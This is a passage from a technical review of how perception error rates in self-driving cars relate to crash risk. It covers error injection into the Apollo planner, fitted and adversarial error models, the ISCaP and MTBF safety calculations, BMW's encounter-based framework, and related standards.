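The plus sign is loose notation, since an error can shift an object's position, remove the object or add one that isn't there. Their model has three parts. The time part describes how errors begin, last and end. The position part divides the car's surroundings into zones, because a detector does worse on distant objects and on objects that only one sensor covers. The third part describes conditions such as darkness or fog.

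Suppose a car is approaching a stationary pedestrian at 14 m/s and receives ten frames a second. The model might alter four frames like this:

| Frame | True distance | Error | Distance the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 m | missed | none |
| 2 | 23.6 m | 4% too far | 24.5 m |
| 3 | 22.2 m | 2% too near | 21.8 m |
| 4 | 20.8 m | missed | none |

The planner would calculate a closing speed of about 27 m/s from frames 2 and 3 alone, nearly twice the true value, even though both distances are accurate to within 4%.

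In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), Innes and Ramamoorthy explain that the method assumes the stand-in doesn't have to process images as long as it makes the same errors as the real detector in the same situation. It also assumes that a few "salient" variables describe the situation well enough to predict those errors. They estimate that rendering and processing images would require about ten times as much computation per simulation. The main doubt about the method is whether a few variables are enough to predict the detector's errors.

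### Piazzoni's experiments with Apollo

Piazzoni and colleagues tested the planner of Apollo 3.5 in LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. They bypassed Apollo's own perception and had the simulator send Apollo an altered object list. They ran each combination of situation and error model at least 30 times.

| Situation | Errors added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle at 7, 10 or 15 m/s to a red light | missed detections in gaps of varying length | long gaps caused collisions |
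| Pedestrian standing in the road | random errors of up to 12% in distance and 1.5° in direction (standard deviations) | unsafe even with little or no error |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | the same position errors | little effect on safety |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | detection in every frame, but frequent loss of the track | no braking when track loss was frequent |

Piazzoni and colleagues then used a two-state Markov chain to control whether the planner received detections of the vehicle ahead. They varied the share of time in which the vehicle was detected, from none to all, and the average time between state changes, up to 10 seconds. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection share only up to about 75% and then levelled off. The longest gap in detection had a much larger effect on collisions. Even with a low detection share, the car could avoid a collision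 if the gaps were short enough, as the earlier comparison of two detectors with equal recall suggested.

However, the 75% figure should not become a general requirement, because it describes one version of one planner in one kind of situation. Thirty runs is also a small sample. If a set-up crashes in 5% of drives, about one in five batches of 30 drives will show no crash. Runs with a low detection share also tend to contain longer gaps, so the results do not completely separate the effect of detection share from that of gap length.

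The finding about gap length has held up better. In the highway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), removing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average because the controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers 18,356 simulations with six types of error. Missed detections and blind regions were the most dangerous, and the length of an error also mattered. Both studies used invented errors, so they show how a planner responds to a long gap but not how often a real detector produces one.

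### Why a crossing pedestrian changes the ranking

Piazzoni and colleagues designed the last test in the table to imitate a fatal crash in 2018. The planner received a detection of the pedestrian in every frame, so recall was 100%. But with a set probability, the system lost the pedestrian's track and treated the next detection as a new object. As this probability approached 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that the car and pedestrian's paths would cross, and did not brake.

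Suppose the planner needs five linked detections to estimate a speed. If the tracker loses the pedestrian in one frame out of ten, the planner has five linked detections 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the tracker loses the pedestrian in half of the frames, the planner has them only 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

In the vehicle-following test, the lead vehicle was always in the car's path, so a single detection of its position was enough reason to brake. A pedestrian 3 metres to the side of the path, walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, will reach it in two seconds, but their current position gives no reason to brake. The planner needs their speed and direction, which it can only get from a continuous track. Frequent short interruptions in detection were therefore easier to handle than rare long ones when the car was following a vehicle, but they were dangerous when they broke the track of a crossing pedestrian.

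This is a problem for any single ranking of errors. A tester who counted only long detection gaps would pass the system that failed to brake for the pedestrian. A tracking score that penalises identity changes would flag that system, but might also penalise one that follows other vehicles safely.

### Failures in the planner

Apollo failed to handle a pedestrian standing in the road even when the position errors were tiny or absent, so Piazzoni and colleagues concluded that the planner was at fault. Without a run on the true object list, which is easy to do with error injection, a tester might have blamed the perception errors and spent months improving the detector.

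The same problem occurs with newer systems. UniAD, a driving model with readable perception output, crashed in two thirds of the scenarios in a photorealistic simulator, according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026). To find out whether perception or planning was responsible, the study ran sixteen conventional planners on UniAD's perception. Nine drove better than UniAD's own planner, so UniAD's perception was good enough to support better driving. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), one planner succeeded in only 56.8% of events even with the true objects as input, so a perfect detector would not have solved its problems.

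### Fitting the errors to a real perception system

Piazzoni and colleagues chose the errors in their 2020 experiments by hand. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) replaced them with errors from Apollo's perception software, which they ran on the nuScenes recordings. They divided the car's surroundings into zones, using 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and gave each zone four levels of visibility. Each combination of zone and visibility level had seven parameters, which covered a Markov chain for missed detections and a distribution of position errors. Where a zone had little data, they used data from neighbouring zones.

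They fitted this model to three sets of sensors and ran each one 500 times in three scenarios with Apollo 5.0. The table shows the share of runs in which the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they considered as serious as a collision.

| Sensors | Crossing pedestrian | Slow vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
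| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the crossing pedestrian about as often as the others did, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not detect the coming collision. In the 2020 experiments, position errors had hardly affected safety, probably because their range was chosen by hand and was too small. This supports fitting the errors to data. With the camera model, the combined scenario was safer than the one with only the pedestrian because the vehicle ahead slowed the car down.

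Fitting still leaves some arbitrary choices. Piazzoni and colleagues counted a detection as a match if it was within 10 metres of the real object, so their model treats as large position errors many pairs that a stricter tester would record as a miss and a false detection. The model also draws each position error separately, so an object can jump back and forth between frames when a real camera might have placed it consistently too far away. The labels come only twice a second, too rarely to measure short gaps. The 99.2% may therefore reflect the error model as much as the cameras.

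Piazzoni and colleagues say a proper check would compare the simulated drives with physical tests of the same car using its real perception. They consider matching the error statistics easier but less convincing. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) reports that a simple stand-in model and the full detector gave similar precision, recall and vehicle paths in a simulator. This shows, though only on artificial sensor data, that a simple model can imitate a detector's effect on driving.

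*CoPEM* (2022) extends perception error models to vehicles that share their detections. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses such models to design controllers that account for perception errors.

### Small errors that still cause crashes

Random draws from an error model mostly produce typical errors. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023), from the British company Five, instead describes a search for errors that score well on common perception metrics but still make a planner crash the simulated car. The tests covered two planners in five simulated scenarios, with a tracker between the object list and the planner.

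They had first adjusted the system until 100 random draws from a fitted error model caused no collision in any scenario. The search still found failures in all five scenarios. The table shows the errors it found when maximising a score that weights the nuScenes detection score and the avoidance of long gaps equally.

| Scenario | Missed detections | Mean position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
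| Following a vehicle | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

Most of these scores were higher than any achieved on the nuScenes validation scenes by BEVFusion, the real detector on which the error model was based. The errors were concentrated when the car was close to the other vehicle. In some cases, small position errors shifted gradually over several frames and misled the tracker, so adding a penalty for long gaps did not solve the problem. Simple following was the scenario in which it was hardest to cause a failure, which agrees with the earlier finding that a planner can tolerate many missed detections when the other vehicle stays in its path.

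A high perception score evidently cannot rule out a crash, but this does not show how often such crashes would happen. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the errors, most of the crashes disappeared while the scores stayed high, so each failure occurred only in a small region of possible errors. They could not calculate the combined probability of all such regions, and concluded that they could not show whether it was above or below a safety limit.

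The 100 harmless draws do not settle this either, since a system that crashes in 3% of runs would complete 100 runs without a crash about one time in twenty. The errors were fairly likely under the fitted model, but that model treats each object in each frame separately, so it does not show whether a real detector would produce a series of small errors in the same direction.

### False detections and lasting occlusions

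The models by Piazzoni and by Sadeghi generate no false detections, which are harder to imitate because their causes, such as a reflection or a roadside sign, are often missing from the simulator's list of objects. Leaving them out can hide much of the effect of perception on driving. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) compared a detector at two image resolutions. The choice of resolution affected the planner's result in 45 situations, but in only 6 after they removed the false detections.

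In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to produce false detections as well as misses and position errors. The network processes the whole scene at once, so it can imitate duplicate boxes or errors that are similar across a row of parked cars. They fitted it to three camera detectors on nuScenes and compared its effect on a planner with that of the real detections. They measured the share of scenes in which the planned path hit another object within three seconds.

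| Detector | Real detections | Modelled detections | Worst plausible errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% |

The close match in the first two columns is better evidence than a match in error statistics, because it concerns the planner's output. But the test was open loop. The model also generates each object list from the current scene without using its own earlier output, so the match does not show that the model reproduces the length of detection gaps.

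The pattern of missed detections can matter even when their number is right. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, imitated a lidar detector in two ways. One method dropped vehicles at random, matching the detector's miss rate at each distance. The other, a neural network called MIDAR, predicted misses from each vehicle's size and position and from what stood between it and the sensor.

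They then used the detections to reconstruct the movements of all traffic on a simulated motorway. With MIDAR, the mean position error of the reconstructed paths was within 0.2% of the result with the real detector. With random misses, the error was 10% too low, which made perception appear more useful than it was. A truck hides the same cars for many frames, while a car missed at random is detected again a moment later. The task was traffic monitoring, not a test of a vehicle's planner, but a planner also depends on continuous tracks.

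### Missing information about appearance

MIDAR does not receive the colour of a vehicle, the weather or the angle of the sun. Given one detected and one missed vehicle, it scored the detected one higher 94% of the time in simulation but 86% on real nuScenes data. Zhu and Feng attribute the difference to real scenes being more complex and noisy. Some of that complexity probably comes from differences in appearance that are missing from MIDAR's inputs.

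Leaving appearance out of an error model can matter most for long gaps in detection, because a two-state Markov chain does not allow for some objects being harder to detect than others. For example, a detector might have a per-frame miss rate of 1% for 90% of pedestrians and 80% for the other 10%, who wear dark clothes at dusk. A two-state Markov chain fitted to all the pedestrians together would give the right overall miss rate, 8.9%. But it would predict that one pedestrian in 800 goes undetected for their first 14 frames, when the true figure is about one in 230.

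Adding clothing and light to the conditions would fix this example, but the engineer has to know which features matter, label them in the recordings and include them in the simulator. Each added condition also leaves less data for each combination of conditions. With simulated images, the detector processes whatever is in the picture, so its errors don't depend on a chosen list of conditions, but the images have to show dark clothes at dusk realistically.

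### Errors from one driving style in another

An error model can also fail when the driving changes. Pham Cong and Luong fitted an error profile on the KITTI recordings and used it to predict the recall gap between the two image resolutions on nuPlan, another driving dataset. The predicted gap was 0.34, but the measured gap was 0.12. The datasets also differ in cameras and streets, so this result shows only that errors do not transfer reliably.

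A difference in speed alone could make a recorded error wrong for the simulated drive. Suppose a recorded driver passes a row of trees at 7 m/s and the detector loses a pedestrian behind them for one second. The trees hide the pedestrian along 7 metres of road, which a car at 14 m/s would cover in half a second. If the model replays a one-second gap, the faster car travels 14 metres without detecting the pedestrian, and the simulation exaggerates the danger. If a slow computer caused the gap, one second would be correct at both speeds. An engineer therefore needs to know the cause of a gap as well as its length.

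The mismatch can also make a system look too safe. Human drivers slow down for pedestrians, so recordings contain few fast approaches at close range. The 2023 model by Piazzoni and colleagues has no separate setting for the car's speed, and it fills zones that have no data using data from neighbouring zones. A planner that brakes late will take the simulated car into these fast, close approaches, where the model is based on the least data about the detector's behaviour.

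## The case for linking frame error rates to crash rates

Error injection shows how one planner responds to realistic errors in chosen scenarios, but a safety claim covers the whole operational design domain. Supporters of the fourth position connect the two with an explicit calculation. They keep the frame-level test and write down every step from a missed frame to a crash, so an assessor can check each number and assumption.

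Measuring the crash rate directly takes a very long time. Human drivers on German motorways have a severe crash about once in 130,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, its manufacturer would need about 390,000 hours of driving without a severe crash, and a major software update could make that evidence out of date. Perception errors are far more common than crashes, so engineers can measure their rate with much less driving.

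Frame error rates are hard to connect to crash rates. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point to two sample claims in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector identifies traffic lights correctly in 87% of images. The templates do not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

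### Error rate times exposure

The simplest link is a multiplication. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, a paper from Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, use

crash rate = rate of dangerous perception errors × share of time in which such an error would cause a crash

The second factor is exposure. The full model sums this product over error types, speed ranges and road types. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1 divided by the crash rate.

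An error counts as dangerous only if it changes the planner's safety decision. When the car is following another vehicle, this means the real distance is below the RSS safety distance but the perceived distance is above it. For a missed vehicle, the perceived distance is infinite.

Oboril and colleagues took their human baseline from official statistics. In 2019, German motorways had 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such crash every 1.3 × 10⁵ hours. They suggest that automated vehicles should do 10 to 100 times better.

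They estimated exposure from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They treated a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the time to collision was under five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
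| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Total | | | 0.199 |

The paper gives the total as 0.176 in one place, but its results use 0.199. To go 10⁵ hours between severe crashes, a car could have at most 1/(10⁵ × 0.199) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, or about one every 20,000 hours.

Confirming such a low error rate would take about 60,000 hours of labelled driving without a dangerous miss, compared with 300,000 hours to confirm the crash rate directly. The exposure factor therefore reduces the work only fivefold. Engineers can save more work by running each new detector on the same recordings.

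The exposure figure also has weaknesses. Human drivers produced the HighD traffic, and an automated car that keeps longer gaps would be in fewer dangerous situations. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added. They left out false detections because, in this traffic, a phantom object would have serious consequences only if it caused hard braking for more than a second.

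The multiplication is also accurate only if errors and dangerous situations are independent, and if every dangerous error in a dangerous situation leads to a crash. Neither condition quite holds. Spray from a hard-braking truck could hide the truck when a miss matters most. And a car four seconds from a collision can usually miss the obstacle in one frame and still avoid it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the relationship between error probability and accident risk in its simulations as complex, and concludes that perception failures cannot be treated as isolated events.

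### Missed frames and miss events

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, from measured errors to a crash rate. They knew of no large enough public perception dataset for motorways, so they used the Lyft dataset, with 25,200 frames recorded over 5,040 seconds. They tested the PointPillars detector and assumed the worst case, in which the car was driving at the speed limit towards stationary vehicles. The detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total.

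Seventeen missed frames in 1.4 hours is a rate of 12.1 per hour, although the paper gives the unit as "per second". Three miss events in the same period is only 2.1 per hour.

| What the tester counts | Errors per hour | Crashes per hour (× 0.199) | Time between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 12.1 | 2.4 | 25 minutes |
| Miss events | 2.1 | 0.43 | 2.3 hours |

The paper counts missed frames and gives a time between failures of 1,523 seconds, or about 25 minutes. This method treats each frame as a new situation, so a car that goes undetected for ten frames counts as ten chances to crash. The result therefore depends on the sensor's frame rate. At ten frames a second instead of five, the same three misses would cover about 34 frames, and the estimated time between crashes would halve even though perception was no worse.

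Counting events avoids this problem but gives a one-frame miss the same weight as a three-second miss. The paper does not give the individual lengths of the three misses. Suppose only misses of at least 1.4 seconds, or seven frames at this rate, are dangerous. If the three lasted 6, 6 and 5 frames, none was dangerous. If they lasted 15, 1 and 1 frames, one was, and if they lasted 7, 7 and 3, two were.

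Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate does not reflect how long each miss lasts. In their example, one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of 5 frames both give an error rate of 0.5 over 1,000 frames, although the practical difference is significant. They planned to add duration to the model later.

Both times in the table are at least tens of thousands of times shorter than the human baseline. Oboril and colleagues chose the detector only to illustrate the method, and a gap this large is unsurprising for a single academic detector with a recall of about 90%.

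### The ISCaP template

Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, include the length of a miss in their argument. Their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for the part of a safety case that connects the vehicle to the detector. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario in which perception errors could cause a crash, and describe the pattern of errors that would do so.
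2. Show that without this pattern, perception errors would not cause a crash in the scenario.
3. Estimate how often the scenario occurs, how often the pattern occurs within it, and how often a crash follows.
4. Divide the scenario by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding.
5. For each condition, give a formula that links the pattern to the error rate on single frames.
6. Measure that error rate and add an allowance for sampling error.

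Every estimate is an upper limit, and the limits multiply:

crash probability ≤ crash share × pattern probability × exposure

The result is a probability per state, a snapshot of the drive at the detector's frame rate. The developer repeats the procedure for other scenarios, adds up the results, and includes an allowance for crashes that no scenario covers. Salay and colleagues suggest that an NHTSA list of pre-crash situations could help with this allowance, because it accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. However, those are crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in other ways.

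The template is practical for a detector that engineers retrain often, because a new version changes the error rates in step 6 but usually leaves the other limits the same. A developer can also work backwards from a permitted crash rate to the maximum frame error rate for each scenario.

### The stopped-car example

Salay and colleagues work through one scenario, in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s). It starts braking gently about 35 metres away and should stop 4 metres short. Braking takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames at ten frames a second.

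The tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and the car then stops braking and may accelerate. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that the shortest interruption in braking that leads to a crash is 0.48 seconds, starting 19.65 metres from the vehicle. This lasts five frames, so the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames for a crash to occur.

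If each frame has the same independent chance *p* of a miss, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

sum from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k)

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. To estimate *p*, Salay and colleagues ran PointPillars on frames from KITTI that had a car ahead. They separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there.

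| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on miss rate (99% interval) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume that every such approach ends in a crash. They also assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, once every 500 metres. It travels 1.11 metres per state, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or 0.0022. The final limit is

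1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state.

At ten states a second, an hour has 36,000 states, so the limit is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in roughly 126 hours. As a check, a car travelling at 40 km/h passes 80 intersections an hour, and 80 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ is also about 0.008.

Some of these assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as that there is a stopped car at every intersection and that every long gap causes a crash. A developer could replace the assumed crash share of 1 with a simulated one, like the 27.3% in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, but the simulation would have to use the same car and scenario.

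### The effect of assuming independent misses

The formula's least cautious assumption is that misses are independent. If the detector instead either detects the stopped vehicle throughout the approach or misses it throughout, with a miss rate of 0.067, the probability of at least 14 misses in an ordinary scene is 0.067 rather than 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, about 5,800 times larger.

The same miss rate could make dangerous gaps more common than this. An approach has an average of 0.067 × 55, or 3.7, missed frames. If misses always came in blocks of exactly 14, the shortest dangerous gap, up to 3.7/14, or 26%, of approaches could have one.

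| Pattern of misses | Ordinary approaches with at least 14 misses | Upper limit on crashes per hour, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001% | 0.008 |
| All 55 frames or none | 6.7% | 5.5 |
| Blocks of exactly 14 frames | 26% | 22 |

The frame-level score is the same in all three rows, so it cannot tell an assessor which row applies.

Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses, including scattered ones that the tracker would bridge. This builds in a large margin if misses are independent, because the tracker drops the vehicle only after nine misses in a row, which would happen in roughly one approach in a billion. But the margin disappears if misses persist from frame to frame, because they are then consecutive.

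The independence assumption also makes a weak detector look very safe. By the same formula, a car whose detector has a true miss rate of 4.5% per frame would crash into a stopped car only about once in 120,000 hours. That is close to the human baseline, although the baseline covers severe crashes on motorways. It is hard to believe that a car could drive this safely if its detector missed a stopped vehicle in one frame out of 22.

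In their conclusions, Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

Such a division would help only if the developer knew how common the unusual vehicles were. If one stopped vehicle in 10,000 were of a kind the detector always missed, perhaps a low trailer or a car with a strange load, these vehicles alone would cause 0.008 crashes an hour, the entire published limit. A test on 1,546 frames would probably not include one.

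### The 67 crowded frames

The crowded scenes contribute 89% of the published total although they make up less than 5% of all scenes. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes (0.045) than in ordinary ones (0.052), so the 89% share alone doesn't show that the detector needs to improve in crowds.

The small sample accounts for the large contribution. The detector missed the car ahead in 3 of the 67 crowded frames, a rate of 0.045, and the allowance for sampling error raises this rate to 0.110. With the formula for 14 misses, a rate of 0.045 would give a probability of a dangerous approach of about 1 × 10⁻⁷, and the allowance makes that probability almost 20,000 times larger.

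If the developer tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the upper limit would fall to 0.059. The limit on crashes would fall to about a ninth of the published figure, with no change to the detector.

However, the published allowance is probably too small, because Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact 99% binomial interval has an upper end of about 0.154. This raises the probability of a dangerous crowded approach to 0.036 and the limit on crashes to about 0.12 an hour, or one every eight hours. Both calculations treat the 67 frames as independent, so they would be less reliable if several frames showed the same car.

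If misses last for the whole approach, crowded scenes contribute only about 7% of the total, so the small number of them in the sample hardly matters. The developer would then do better to record whole approaches than to collect more single frames.

### From a confusion matrix to a requirement

In this example, ISCaP covers missed objects, but a detector can also assign an object the wrong class. A confusion matrix gives the probability of each reported class for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses such a matrix to calculate the probability that a car meets a driving requirement.

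In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the pavement next to cell 57, and must not stop there otherwise. At each step, the detector reports a pedestrian, another object or an empty pavement, and the car can change its speed by one cell per step. The controller stops the car in cell 56 for a pedestrian, slows it to one cell per step for another object and speeds it up for an empty pavement.

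The method lists every combination of position and speed, then uses the confusion matrix to calculate the probability of moving from each combination to the next. The result is a Markov chain. Badithela and colleagues write the requirement in a formal logic similar to the spatio-temporal perception logic described earlier. A standard program called a model checker can then calculate the probability that the car meets the requirement.

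In one of their matrices, the detector labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 of 15 cases, as another object in 2 and as an empty pavement in 3. A car that starts at ten cells per step has just enough room to stop. It must slow down at every step, so the detector has to report a pedestrian or another object nine times in a row, and then a pedestrian at the last step. The probability is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089

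The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too high.

This calculation also draws a new label at every step, independently of the last. If the detector instead kept its first label throughout the approach, the car would stop in 10 of 15 cases, or 67%. Assuming independence makes the system look worse here, because a single wrong label at any step can prevent the car from stopping, but better in the ISCaP example, where a crash requires many misses. A developer therefore needs to check which kind of failure the requirement involves before treating independence as a cautious assumption.

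Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none. With a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.75, their formula gives a 15% chance at each step of reporting a pedestrian on an empty pavement. Maximising either score alone would break one of the requirements, so a developer can use the calculation to balance the two for a particular controller.

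Their second paper, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), made the matrices more relevant to driving. It uses a separate matrix for each range of distances. It also scores the information the planner needs, such as whether any pedestrian is at the crossing, instead of scoring each pedestrian.

The second change can make a large difference. Suppose five pedestrians are waiting together and the detector finds each one with probability 0.8. If misses are independent, it finds all five only 33% of the time, but it finds at least one, which is enough to make the car stop, 99.97% of the time. The independence assumption is doubtful here too, since a parked van could hide the whole group. The new matrix doesn't need that assumption because it directly measures how often the detector reports at least one pedestrian.

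Badithela and colleagues tested this on nuScenes with YOLOv3, an image detector, and found that the new matrices gave less pessimistic results than ordinary ones. However, the researchers still assumed that pedestrians stand still and that the detector places every object correctly.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates the probability that a car has had an accident by a given time, allowing for perception failures in different braking states. Accidents were visibly more likely with a failure probability of 10⁻³ than with 10⁻⁴. The study set these probabilities by hand, so a developer would still have to measure them.

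### Counting failures per encounter

A developer can avoid the assumption about frames by counting whole encounters. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Each time the car approaches an obstacle, engineers record the distance at which each sensor detects it and measures its position and speed accurately enough. If a sensor misses the obstacle throughout the approach, that counts as one failure, however many frames it lasts.

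They then calculate

injury rate = encounters per hour × probability of failure × probability of a crash × probability of injury

The paper's numbers are illustrative. One example assumes that a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, that every failure causes a crash, and that one crash in ten is fatal. If the permitted rate for this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, the system may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or one in two million.

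No test track could stage two million encounters, so Werling and colleagues divide the task among three sensors. The car brakes if at least two of its camera, lidar and radar channels call for it. Suppose the three channels fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(encounters + 2), which prevents a channel with no observed failures from getting a probability of zero. The probabilities are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and the chance that at least two channels fail is

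p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete system without looking inside it would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

This method no longer requires errors to be independent between frames, but it does require them to be independent between sensors. If heavy spray blinded both the camera and the lidar in one encounter out of 10,000, the probability of failure would rise about tenfold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

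BMW's engineers use different types of sensor and train each channel on separate data to make shared failures less likely. They include known common causes in the model. For example, rain shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery, so treating the two effects separately would underestimate the risk. Werling and colleagues admit that shared failures are hard to estimate when failures of any kind are rare.

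The complete version of the lane example uses 100,000 simulated encounters with randomly drawn speeds, positions and detection distances. The simulation gave 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries an hour, about seven times the 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ assumed for human drivers in all scenarios together. The car's speed affected the risk most. The engineers in the example therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane, and left the detectors unchanged.

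This method has come closer to practical use than the others in this section. Werling and colleagues report that the framework supported the regulatory approval of BMW's system, and that monitoring shows the system operating within expected norms. But they don't publish the real failure rates or the monitoring data, so outsiders cannot check whether the calculation predicted the results.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

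Safety standards require developers to connect vehicle safety to component performance, but specify little of the method. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 suggests dividing an acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers pass safety requirements down from the vehicle function to the system and then to the AI system within it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says the requirements for the AI system should also account for the range of inputs it will receive and for weaknesses found during operation.

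This provides a place in the process for a figure such as a maximum miss rate, but does not explain how to calculate it. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already divided the vehicle's permitted risk into error rates for each component. They argue that no standard method exists for doing this for cars that drive without constant human supervision.

According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also encourages developers to set out the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the argument and evidence for it. ISCaP uses the same notation, so a developer could insert its calculation into such a safety case. The paper adds that a convincing case for a learned component needs evidence on data quality, robustness, and performance under varied conditions.

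UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). If so, a developer who used ISCaP's formula would need evidence that misses are independent, for instance from measuring the lengths of detection gaps on recorded approaches. The paper also concludes that existing standards, including UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

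## Whether frame-level scores predict what the vehicle does

The search by Sadeghi and colleagues found perception errors that cause a crash even though the frame-level score stays high, so a high score doesn't guarantee safe driving. The score could still be a useful predictor if models that score higher usually drive better. Several research groups have checked this by testing the same networks on fixed data and in a closed loop, and they disagree. The best-known studies used networks that steer a car, not object detectors.

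### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) used Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three public networks from a 2016 competition. Each takes images from a front camera and outputs a steering angle. The networks were trained on 33,808 real images from one human driver's journey in sunny weather.

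Ul Haq and colleagues generated 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They chose them so that every pair of settings, such as snow and a curved road, occurred together at least once. They then tested each network in two ways:

- In the open-loop ("offline") test, the simulator drove the car along its lane and recorded the images and the correct steering angles. The network's score was its mean steering error over the whole run.
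- In the closed-loop ("online") test, the network steered the car. Its score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane.

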